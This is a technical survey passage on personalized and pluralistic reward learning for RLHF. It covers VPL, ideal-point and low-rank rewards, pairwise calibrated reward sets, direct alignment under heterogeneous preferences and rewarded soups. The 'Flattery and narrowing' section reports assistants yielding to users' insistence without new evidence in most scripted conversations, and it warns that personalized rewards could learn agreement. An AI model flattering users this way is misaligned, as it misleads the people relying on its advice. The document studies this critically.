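In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues describe each user by a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers representing whatever makes that person's choices differ from other people's. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same response can score high for one user and low for another. The method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, not demographic data.

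A second network, the *encoder*, estimates $z$. In the version for language models, an existing language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. For each of a user's comparisons, typically eight, the encoder combines the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. It then merges the results across comparisons and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over $z$. To score a new response, the system draws a $z$ from this distribution, attaches it to the response's vector and passes both through a small network.

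The two networks train together. Ideally they would maximize the probability of each observed choice, averaged over every possible $z$, but that average is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximizes a quantity that can never exceed the log of this probability, called a variational lower bound. If $C_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$ that the encoder receives, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z)-r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

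The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood from ordinary RLHF, with rewards that now depend on $z$. It improves only if the encoder's output helps predict what this user chooses. The second term penalizes the encoder's distribution $q$ for moving away from a fixed or learned normal distribution $p(z)$, the *prior*, which describes users in general. If a user's answers reveal little, the penalty keeps their distribution wide. It also keeps users' values of $z$ in the region the prior covers, which matters because the policy is later trained on values drawn from the prior. With $\kappa=1$, the formula is the true lower bound.

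If the penalty is too strong, the encoder can output the same distribution for every user. The reward model then ignores $z$, and VPL becomes an ordinary single reward model. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure, known as posterior collapse, in simulated control tasks with long horizons. Poddar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.0001 in one of their language experiments and to 0 in the other. At 0, nothing in the objective encourages the encoder to represent uncertainty, so that experiment tests whether a network can infer a user's type from a few answers, but not whether its output distribution is a good measure of uncertainty.

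### Rewards on different scales

A developer can then train one policy that also takes $z$ as an input, and set $z$ for each user from their answers. Poddar and colleagues found this training difficult because the learned rewards differed greatly in size between values of $z$. In their example, one reward function scores two responses 100 and 50 and another scores them 50 and 0, yet both fit the same choices equally well.

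That example shows only a shift in rewards, which doesn't change a user's best policy. Rewards also differ in scale between users, as they do between groups, because people who choose more consistently get more widely spread rewards. If someone always prefers detailed answers, a wider gap between the rewards for detailed answers and less detailed ones always fits their choices better, so the size of the gap also depends on when training stopped.

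The fix replaces each reward with the chance that this user would prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

This is the Borda score, calculated for one person instead of a population. It lies between 0 and 1 and never changes which response is the user's favourite. But it discards some information about how strong the user's preferences are, as it did in the D/M/S example.

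### Tests on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues first tried VPL on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to put a bowl in whichever of five places in the home its user preferred. A single reward model learned the most popular place, the desk, while VPL recovered the rankings of all five users. The distribution over $z$ also let the system ask for the comparisons expected to reveal the most about the user, so it needed only half as many answers for the same performance.

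The language experiments tested reward models without training a policy. In the first, called Pets, two kinds of simulated user both liked birds best and rabbits least, but disagreed about cats and dogs. The other two used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses rated on several qualities. Each simulated user cared about only one quality. One test had two kinds of user (helpfulness or honesty), and the other had four. The table shows the percentage of users' choices that reward models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly.

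| Method | Pets, cats against dogs | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback, two kinds of user | UltraFeedback, four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates how much the reward for a response varies across people, but it cannot match each reward to a person.

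With two kinds of user, the single reward model could not do better than 50% because it ignored which user it was predicting for. The researchers had removed every pair on which the two kinds agreed, so any prediction that was right for one kind was wrong for the other. This also made the users easy to tell apart, because each of the eight answers concerned a pair on which they disagreed. With four kinds of user, some answers didn't distinguish between all four, and VPL's lead fell from 25 points to 8.

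VPL's results are better judged against a test in which every user cared only about honesty, where an ordinary reward model reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. With two kinds of user, VPL came within a few points of the ordinary model's score on that test. It also stayed ahead of the other methods when a quarter of the user's answers were flipped at random. But real people don't fall into two or four kinds, and Poddar and colleagues name the lack of large datasets from diverse real users as a main limitation.

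### Ideal points and basis rewards

An older idea from psychology gives the hidden variable a more definite meaning. In the *ideal point* model, responses are points in a space, each person has a favourite point, and they prefer whatever lies closer to it. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long will choose 180 words over 50 and also over 600. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, apply this to reward models. They write a user's ideal point as a weighted average of $K$ prototypes that all users share, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1:

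$$a_u=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k,\qquad r_u(x,y)=-\big\|f(x,y)-f(a_u)\big\|^2.$$

Training learns the prototypes, each user's weights and the map $f$, which arranges the space so that distance matches people's judgments. For a new user, the system only has to learn new weights. Before they answer anything, it can place them at the average of earlier users. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, since a user may want a long answer about history and a short one about the weather.

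Low-rank methods drop the geometry. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld and colleagues both write each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few *basis rewards*:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,R_k(x,y).$$

The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's film ratings from a few shared dimensions of taste. LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues allow any weights but penalize large ones.

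The two approaches are closer than they look. If $f$ leaves every point where it is, expanding the square for a response at point $v$ gives

$$-\Big\|v-\sum_k w_k p_k\Big\|^2=\sum_k w_k\big(-\|v-p_k\|^2\big)+c,$$

where $c$ depends on the user but not on the response, and so has no effect on any comparison. An ideal-point user is then a low-rank user whose basis rewards measure closeness to each prototype. Bose and colleagues also point out that the second version of PAL is a special case of their formula.

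Learning the basis and the weights together is hard because the objective has many poor local solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They get a starting point from a standard matrix factorization of this table, then refine it by maximizing the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The solution isn't unique, because any invertible mixing of the basis rewards fits the data equally well if the weights change to compensate. A learned basis reward therefore need not match any quality a person could name.

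Once the basis is fixed, ordinary logistic regression estimates a new user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 answers per person. In their test, real users preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

Fitting weights afresh for each new user can work better than VPL's encoder, which has to generalize from the users in its training data. Bose and colleagues compared the methods on simulated users, each a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. They trained on 1,000 users and tested on 1,000 others, with nine answers from each. In a moderately diverse population, VPL was right 93.9% of the time for users it had trained on but only 84.1% for new ones, below the 87.2% of a single reward model. LoRe scored 93.6% for new users. The test favors LoRe, because the simulated users had exactly the structure it assumes, but VPL also did worse than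 a single reward model for new users in PRISM, a dataset of real ratings.

### Three answers from a new user

Suppose a system has learned two basis rewards, which happen to correspond to detail and warmth. A new user puts weight $w$ on detail and $1-w$ on warmth. The table shows how the response they chose differed from the one they rejected in each of three comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in detail | Difference in warmth | Difference in the user's reward |
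|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | $3w-1$ |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | $2w-1$ |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | $3-4w$ |

After the first two answers the best fit is $w=1$, as if the user cared about nothing but detail. In the third comparison they gave up a little detail for a lot of warmth. LoRe would now choose the $w$ that minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(3w-1)-\log\sigma(2w-1)-\log\sigma(3-4w).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $3\sigma(1-3w)+2\sigma(1-2w)=4\sigma(4w-3)$, so $w\approx0.66$. If a later response scores 3 points higher on detail and 2 points lower on warmth than the alternative, the model predicts a 79% chance that this user will choose it.

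The estimate's standard error, calculated from the curvature of the loss, is about 0.39, so almost any weight between 0 and 1 remains plausible. Thirty answers of the same kind would reduce the error to about 0.12. More informative questions would also reduce it. In this example, the third comparison provides more than half of the information because it sets a large gain in warmth against a loss of detail. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise choose the pair of responses whose predicted outcome is most sensitive to the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

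VPL would treat the same answers differently, because its encoder also learns what earlier users were like. Suppose there were two equally common kinds of earlier user, with weights on detail of 0.9 and 0.2. The three answers have a probability of 0.207 for the first kind and 0.128 for the second, so an ideal encoder would give the new user a 62% chance of belonging to the first. If only a fifth of earlier users were of the first kind, the chance would drop to 29%. Taking earlier users into account makes predictions more accurate on average, but someone with unusual tastes has to supply more evidence. Here it would take about nine such answers, instead of three, to make the first kind more likely than the second.

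*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches. It criticizes existing low-rank methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and as a single point, which ignores both what other users are like and how uncertain an estimate from three answers is.

### When other users' data helps

This method fails for a new user if the shared part of the model lacks a dimension that the user cares about. Suppose that every earlier user valued detail and warmth in the same ratio of 2 to 1. The model could learn the combined quality "twice detail plus warmth" from their choices, but could not learn to separate detail from warmth. It could not represent a new user who likes warmth and dislikes detail, even after training on another thousand users with the usual ratio.

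In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to turn this intuition into an exact condition. The theory concerns *regret*, the total reward that users lose over time when the system recommends something other than their best response. The condition is that users' weights must together cover every direction in which an error in the shared basis could change some user's best response. Kang proves that if this holds, regret stays below a fixed limit even for a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate. If it fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for any learner in a broad class.

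The second half of this result appears never to apply, because the diversity condition can't fail under Kang's own assumptions. Kang also assumes that the set of candidate models is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and that every user's best response beats the next best by some minimum margin. For the condition to fail, there would have to be pairs of candidates that give users ever closer weights and predict these users' choices ever more similarly, but still recommend different responses. In the limit, such a pair would agree on the score of every response, and because of the minimum margin they would then have to recommend the same ones. The theorem about learning from a fixed dataset doesn't list the diversity condition as a requirement.

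The main simulation doesn't fill the gap, because it used one set of ten users who satisfied the condition. The theorems also cover only a fixed set of users, not newcomers, for whom the need for diversity is most obvious. Kang is right that the question is open in practice, and notes that some studies find personalized reward models no better than ordinary ones.

### Comparisons without names

VPL and the low-rank methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and many datasets don't record this. Kalra and colleagues therefore learn the shared directions from anonymous data. They represent each outcome as a vector, subtract the rejected one from the chosen one, and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction $d_j$, and its opposite, becomes a candidate taste. A new user then answers some comparisons,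 and each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts their answers:

$$k_j\propto\exp\Big(\text{average of }\log\sigma\big(d_j^{\top}(v^+-v^-)\big)\Big),$$

where $v^+$ and $v^-$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected outcomes.

Anonymity does little harm at the PCA step because PCA hardly uses the preferences. Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison reverses the sign of the difference but leaves its contribution to the spread unchanged, so the choices affect PCA only through the average difference. The directions mostly describe how outcomes differ, and the new user's answers are needed to determine which of those differences matter to them. The weights use the average fit instead of the total, so a hundred consistent answers don't make the weights any more decisive than three do.

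The tests used simulated driving and robot tasks, not language models. With anonymous data, the method predicted new users' choices more accurately than VPL in all six settings. In a task where a robot arm reaches for different targets, for example, its accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 52.0% for VPL. It also trained between 54 and more than 1,000 times faster. Accuracy was lower when users' preferences varied more. In a simulated kitchen, it fell from 90% when there were two tasks a user might want done to 72% when there were four.

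Good predictions did not always lead to good behaviour. On four kitchen tasks, policies trained on the anonymous version did what the user wanted only 5% of the time, compared with 10% for VPL and 66% for a version of the new method that knew who had made each comparison.

Kalra and colleagues also criticize VPL for requiring a fixed number of answers from each user. This criticism applies to the version for control tasks but not to the language version, which can combine any number of comparisons. Poddar and colleagues used between two and eight in the test with four kinds of user.

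### Flattery and narrowing

A reward model that learns what a person likes may also learn that they like being agreed with. The hidden variable can hold anything that helps to predict a user's choices, and nobody labels its contents. A few answers about car-free streets could reveal a user's politics, and the policy could then slant its answers about taxes or schools to match. Users would see fewer answers that challenged them, and a system that kept learning from their reactions would have fewer chances to learn that they wanted something else. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalized model could become sycophantic or aligned with a malicious user.

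Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that an assistant that agrees with everybody only looks pluralistic. Its answers cover many views overall, but each user hears their own view repeated. They tested this with 198 short scripted conversations in which a user asks for advice, reveals an opinion, and then insists on it without new evidence. In one, the user plans to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and demands confirmation after a cautious reply.

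Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. When the models changed position, human coders judged that the models had given a principled reason only 18% and 11% of the time, respectively.

The researchers also combine several judgments into a "pluralistic repair score" between 0 and 1, which averages 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o. Claude's average doesn't fit their definition. A conversation scores zero unless the second reply acknowledges that its view is only one perspective, and Claude's did so in 11.6% of cases, so the average should be no higher than 0.116. The rates of agreement are easier to interpret, but they overstate the problem somewhat, because the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations and moving toward it could be reasonable.

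Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and it provides little direct evidence about VPL or LoRe because neither assistant used a reward model for individual users. The assistants gave way under pressure even without one, so avoiding personalization would not solve the problem of flattery. The study did not test whether personal rewards make flattery worse, but they obviously could if the model can identify the users who most enjoy agreement.

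The usual reply is that developers can limit what they personalize. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a system's designer could list topics on which the model must ignore the user's preferences and follow a common standard. This would work for vaccine safety or election results, but less well for relationships and work, the subjects of the conversations in which Claude and GPT-4o scored lowest. People reasonably want personalized advice on those subjects, so the list would probably omit them.

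Another way is to limit which qualities can vary, for example by letting users set length and tone while accuracy counts equally for everyone. This is easy when a developer has chosen and named the basis rewards, but much harder when the basis is learned, because agreement may be mixed into several basis rewards, with no single weight to hold fixed.

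## A set of reward models matched to the shares of people who disagree (pairwise calibration)

Personalized reward models usually need a record of who made each comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this record. It replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set of models that must disagree with each other as often as people do. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, models with 60% of the weight should score it higher.

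"Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment" also argues against sorting people into fixed groups, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Demographic traits explain only part of why people disagree, and someone may agree with one group about politics and another about how long answers should be. Each reward model in the set is meant to be a consistent way of judging responses, but it need not represent any particular person or group.

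### Matching the votes

Suppose the set contains reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$, with non-negative weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each reward model votes for whichever response it scores higher, so the share of the weight behind $y$ against $y'$ is

$$\hat p(x,y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let $p^*(x,y,y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$. The set is *$\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated* if

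$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

averaged over prompts and over pairs of responses that a starting policy generates. Because the error is squared, $\varepsilon=0.01$ corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

In the D/M/S example, a reward model that ranks D, M, S with a weight of 0.6 and another that ranks S, M, D with a weight of 0.4 together match the vote split on every pair exactly. A single reward model must put all its weight on one side of each pair, so its best option is to side with the majority. It is then off by 40 percentage points on every pair, which gives a squared error of 0.16.

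### How many reward models it takes

Halpern and colleagues prove that $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward models, rounded up, are enough to keep the average error at or below $\varepsilon$. If we choose $k$ annotators at random and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$, then for any pair, the share of them who prefer $y$ has a variance of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The expected error, averaged over all pairs, is therefore also at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one choice of $k$ annotators has an error no larger than that.

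As in an opinion poll, the number of reward models needed doesn't depend on the size of the population or the number of possible responses. Keeping the typical gap to 10 percentage points takes 25 reward models, and keeping it to 5 points takes 100. But the proof only shows that such a set exists. A developer can't build the set this way because nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function.

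Exact calibration is harder. For a single prompt with $m$ responses, there is always an exactly calibrated set of at most $m(m-1)/2+1$ reward models, or 46 for ten responses, but Halpern and colleagues prove that finding one is NP-hard, even if the developer knows every share $p^*$. Some lists of shares don't fit any population of consistent people, such as one where everybody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A fast way to recognize such lists would also give a fast way to solve a classic NP-hard problem, ordering a set of items while violating as few pairwise demands as possible.

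### Removing outliers

A calibrated set could include a reward model with views that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a *disagreement score* $\Phi$, the chance that the reward model and a random annotator choose differently on a random pair. They count a reward model as an outlier if

$$\Phi>\beta\,\Phi_{\min}+(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score that any reward model could achieve and $\beta\ge2$ is a number the developer chooses (unrelated to the KL penalty). They prove that outliers hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the weight, and that a developer can remove them and keep the error below $\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac{1}{\beta-1}\big)^2$.

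Suppose people agree widely enough that $\Phi_{\min}=0.02$, the typical gap between the set's shares and people's shares is 1 point, and $\beta=11$. Then reward models that disagree with a random annotator more than 34% of the time hold at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them raises the typical gap to at most 11 points.

The theorem is much less useful for a divided population. Reversing a reward model's preferences turns a score of $\Phi$ into $1-\Phi$, so no score can exceed $1-\Phi_{\min}$. Once $\Phi_{\min}$ reaches one third, no reward model can qualify as an outlier. In D/M/S, $\Phi_{\min}$ is 0.4, so the theorem would remove neither the minority's reward model nor an extreme one. The definition of an outlier also measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is.

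### Training one reward model at a time

Searching for all the reward models and weights together is impractical, so Halpern and colleagues add them one by one. They train the first on the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of the majority label. They then calculate the remaining error on each pair, $p-\hat p$, where $p$ is the observed share. The next reward model learns from these errors by minimizing

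$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((p-\hat p)-\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)^2\Big].$$

After each addition they recalculate all the weights.

The formula as printed has a flaw: its effect depends on which response is listed first. Suppose the first reward model ranks the responses D, M, S. It gives D a probability of 1 against M, but only 60% of people prefer D, so the remaining error is −0.4. Fitting $\sigma(r(D)-r(M))$ to −0.4 makes the next reward model rank M above D, as it should. But if M is listed first, the error is +0.4, and fitting $\sigma(r(M)-r(D))$ to 0.4 makes the next model rank D above M again.

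The target $\big(p-(1-\alpha)\hat p\big)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the new reward model's weight, avoids this problem. With $\alpha=0.4$, it equals 0 for D over M and 1 for M over D, and the second reward model learns the ranking S, M, D. Halpern and colleagues may have used something like this in practice, because they mention that their targets can exceed 1. That is possible with this target but not with a difference between two shares.

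The observed shares are noisy, so even a perfect set would have an expected error of 0.06 with four raters and a true split of 60–40. This noise adds the same expected amount to every set's error, so it doesn't change which set is best. For the same reason, one label per pair would be enough in principle, given many more pairs, if it came from a random annotator rather than a majority vote.

### Results on four datasets

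Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight reward models, all based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. The raters were people in three of the datasets and ten existing reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. They compared the sets with an ideal single reward model that matches the majority preference on every pair. On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than the ideal single model on all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

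The benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. If the majority's share on a pair is $p$, the ideal single reward model has an error of $(1-p)^2$. Always predicting a 50–50 split, which requires no knowledge of people's preferences, gives an error of $(p-0.5)^2$. The second error minus the first is $p-0.75$, so the 50–50 prediction has a lower average error whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

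| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority | Error of always predicting 50%, minus the benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | +0.09 |

Two equally weighted reward models that rank every pair in opposite order would produce this 50–50 prediction. On MultiPref, they would easily beat the benchmark without having learned anything about people. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, is more convincing.

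An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would have been a stronger baseline, because it can predict a 60% vote by giving two responses similar scores. In D/M/S, its predictions are within about 3 points of every vote. Low calibration error alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a set of reward models. A set can still be useful, because a single reward model leads to a single policy, however well it predicts the votes.

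The more important question is whether the reward models represent different views. To test this, the researchers generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and had every reward model rank them. The rankings differed, though least on Reddit TL;DR. Some of the difference could be error, because imperfect reward models will disagree even when trained on the same preferences. The published examples differ more in tone and emphasis than in opinion. On a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, five reward models all chose cautious, neutral answers of varying length. On a prompt asking which sport is the hardest to play, the first and the fifth chose the same answer. The researchers didn't train policies on these rewards, so we don't yet know how different such policies would be.

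### Three ways to use the set

A developer would train one policy for each reward model. The developer could then show all the policies' answers, merge them, match a policy to each user, or pick a policy at random for each request, with probability proportional to its reward model's weight. Random choice suits creative work, where a chatbot would otherwise keep repeating a few high-scoring ideas.

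In D/M/S, showing the answers side by side would offer D and S but leave out M, which is nobody's favourite. Merging the answers might recover M. Random choice should return D 60% of the time and S 40%, but the KL penalty changes these shares. With $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, the mixture returns D 57%, M 5% and S 38% of the time. With $\beta=1$, it returns them 35%, 35% and 29% of the time. Calibrated reward models therefore don't guarantee calibrated policies. Halpern and colleagues describe their definition as an approximation that works best when the penalty is weak.

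They also warn against using calibration everywhere. On highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than an answer that mirrors the population's views.

### Two populations with the same votes

Many populations can produce the same pairwise votes. The table compares the original D/M/S population, which has two camps, with one that has three. As before, a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.7 and a third choice 0.

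| | Two camps | Three camps |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60% D, M, S; 40% S, M, D | 20% D, M, S; 40% D, S, M; 40% M, S, D |
| D over M, D over S, M over S | 60% each | 60% each |
| First choices (D / M / S) | 60% / 0% / 40% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| Average utility (D / M / S) | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Prefer both D to M and M to S | 60% | 20% |

Both describe a perfectly calibrated set, and anonymous comparisons give no reason to prefer one to the other. If the developer's set has two camps and the real population has three, a system that picks policies at random will return S 40% of the time, even though nobody ranks it first. M is an acceptable compromise for everybody in the two-camp population, but the last choice of 40% of people in the three-camp one. Halpern and colleagues aim for any set that matches the votes, and acknowledge that pairwise data cannot show which of three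 or more responses people would choose.

Forced choices add another ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or responses, such as indifference, that a two-way choice hides. If 20% of people prefer D to M and the other 80% don't care and pick at random, D also gets 60% of the choices.

The average utilities in the table differ too, so we can't tell from the votes whether D or M is better on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this problem is general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for people who choose without error. The 2025 paper extends it to people whose probability of choosing an option varies smoothly with how strongly they prefer it, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

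### Two answers from the same person

A second comparison from each person can help to tell disagreement from noise. It would also distinguish the populations in the table, as the last row shows.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much a second answer adds. They represent each response as a vector $\phi$ and each person's tastes as a unit vector $\theta$, and assume the person's utility from a response is $\theta\cdot\phi$. A comparison shows whether $\theta\cdot q$ is positive, where $q$ is the difference between the two responses' vectors.

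Suppose the questions cover all directions $q$ evenly. The directions to which a person answers yes are spread symmetrically around $\theta$, so their average points along $\theta$. Averaging over everybody gives the population's average tastes:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q(q)\,q\big],$$

where $Q(q)$ is the share of people who answer yes and $c_d$ depends only on the number of dimensions. The response with the highest $\bar\theta\cdot\phi$ has the highest average utility, so one anonymous comparison per person is enough to find it.

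Ge and colleagues assume much more than Shirali and colleagues, which explains the apparent conflict between their results. Giving every $\theta$ the same length fixes in advance how strongly each person feels overall, which comparisons don't reveal. The method also needs pairs of responses that differ in every possible direction.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person cannot measure how divided people are. If half the population has tastes $\theta$ and the other half $-\theta$, every question splits them 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is, so a population divided over politics gives the same results as one divided over humour. With two comparisons per person, answers to related political questions would be correlated in the first population but not in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of tastes. One question about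 whether a preference is strong would also be enough, provided everyone means the same thing by "strong".

Shirali and colleagues use paired answers to improve direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward for $y$. Suppose half of users gain 4 points of reward from one response over another and half lose 1. The average gain is 1.5. If everyone gained that much, 82% would vote for the first response, but the actual share is 63%. Fitting DPO to that share would give a gain of only 0.5. Two answers per person can be used to estimate how much the gains vary and roughly correct for it. In this example, the correction lowers the predicted share from 82% to 52%, below the actual 63%.

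An exact method exists if every type of user labels every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the gain of type $u$ from $y$ over $y'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose }y)}{P(\text{all types choose }y')}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u\Delta_u},$$

so unanimous pairs alone reveal the total gain, and hence the average. The drawback is that training ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that finds the right policy must do so. With ten types that split evenly and independently, it would use about one pair in 500.

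They tested the method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the users' true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and the policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which a developer can't do with real people, so the experiment doesn't measure how much discarding data would hurt the results. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and relabeling the data with the result.

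### Three options or a stopwatch

Asking each person just one question, which of the three responses is best, would also distinguish the populations in the table. M would get no votes in the two-camp population and 40% in the three-camp one. When there are only three responses and people choose consistently, these first choices and the pairwise votes together determine the share of people who hold each possible ranking.

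In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove more broadly that pairwise comparisons cannot show whether people who like one response also tend to like another, and that best-of-three choices can. They also give an efficient way to estimate these correlations. Chidambaram and colleagues, as summarized in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also recommend going beyond pairwise comparisons when people differ in unobserved ways.

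Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without extra questions. Psychologists often model a choice as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference usually produces a faster answer. In the two-camp population, people who choose D over M gain 0.3, while those who choose M over D gain 0.7. The second group should answer faster, which would suggest that M has the higher average utility even though it loses the vote.

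Echenique, Fallah and colleagues show in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that response-time data can recover the population's average preference without identifying anyone. Their method estimates the threshold from the same data but assumes that all raters share it, so a naturally careful rater might seem indifferent. Long responses also take longer to read, whatever people think of them. Standard preference datasets don't record response times yet, although recording them would be easy.

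### Predicting a spread of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps one reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each response. In one version the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. If an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi_N\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

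where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and other hidden influences on people's choices, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the dataset grows.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of these hidden influences with

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]},$$

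the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. With the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without saying which was which. The method had detected the conflict without any labels for it.

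It is less reliable at identifying which responses people disagree about. In D/M/S, the normal version can match all three 60% votes as closely as one likes by giving D a wide spread and M and S almost none, or equally well by giving S a wide spread and D and M almost none. It also treats the scores of different responses as independent, so it cannot represent that people who love D dislike S. A calibrated set can, because each of its reward models ranks all the responses.

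The spread can still be useful for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 32.1% when they used its average score, but for 13.4% when they judged each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. With the second method, accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. They didn't train a chatbot on these scores.

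Judging a response by its lowest scores resembles the rule in MaxMin-RLHF and has the same weakness, because a few people who dislike long answers would count as much as a few who see a danger.

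## Policies trained separately and blended on request (rewarded soups)

A set of reward models does nothing for users until a developer trains policies on it, and many users will want something between the policies that the individual reward models produce. The obvious way to serve them is to train a policy for every mixture. With reward models $r_1,\dots,r_N$ and weights $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ that add up to 1, each run applies ordinary RLHF to the combined reward

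$$r_\mu(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i\,r_i(x,y).$$

When a policy is trained on a weighted average of rewards, each new set of weights needs another training run. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, covering every combination takes 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

Rame and colleagues need only one training run per reward because they mix the policies afterward. They call the method *rewarded soups*, after "model soups", an earlier technique that averages several trained versions of a model to make it more accurate.

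### Averaging the parameters

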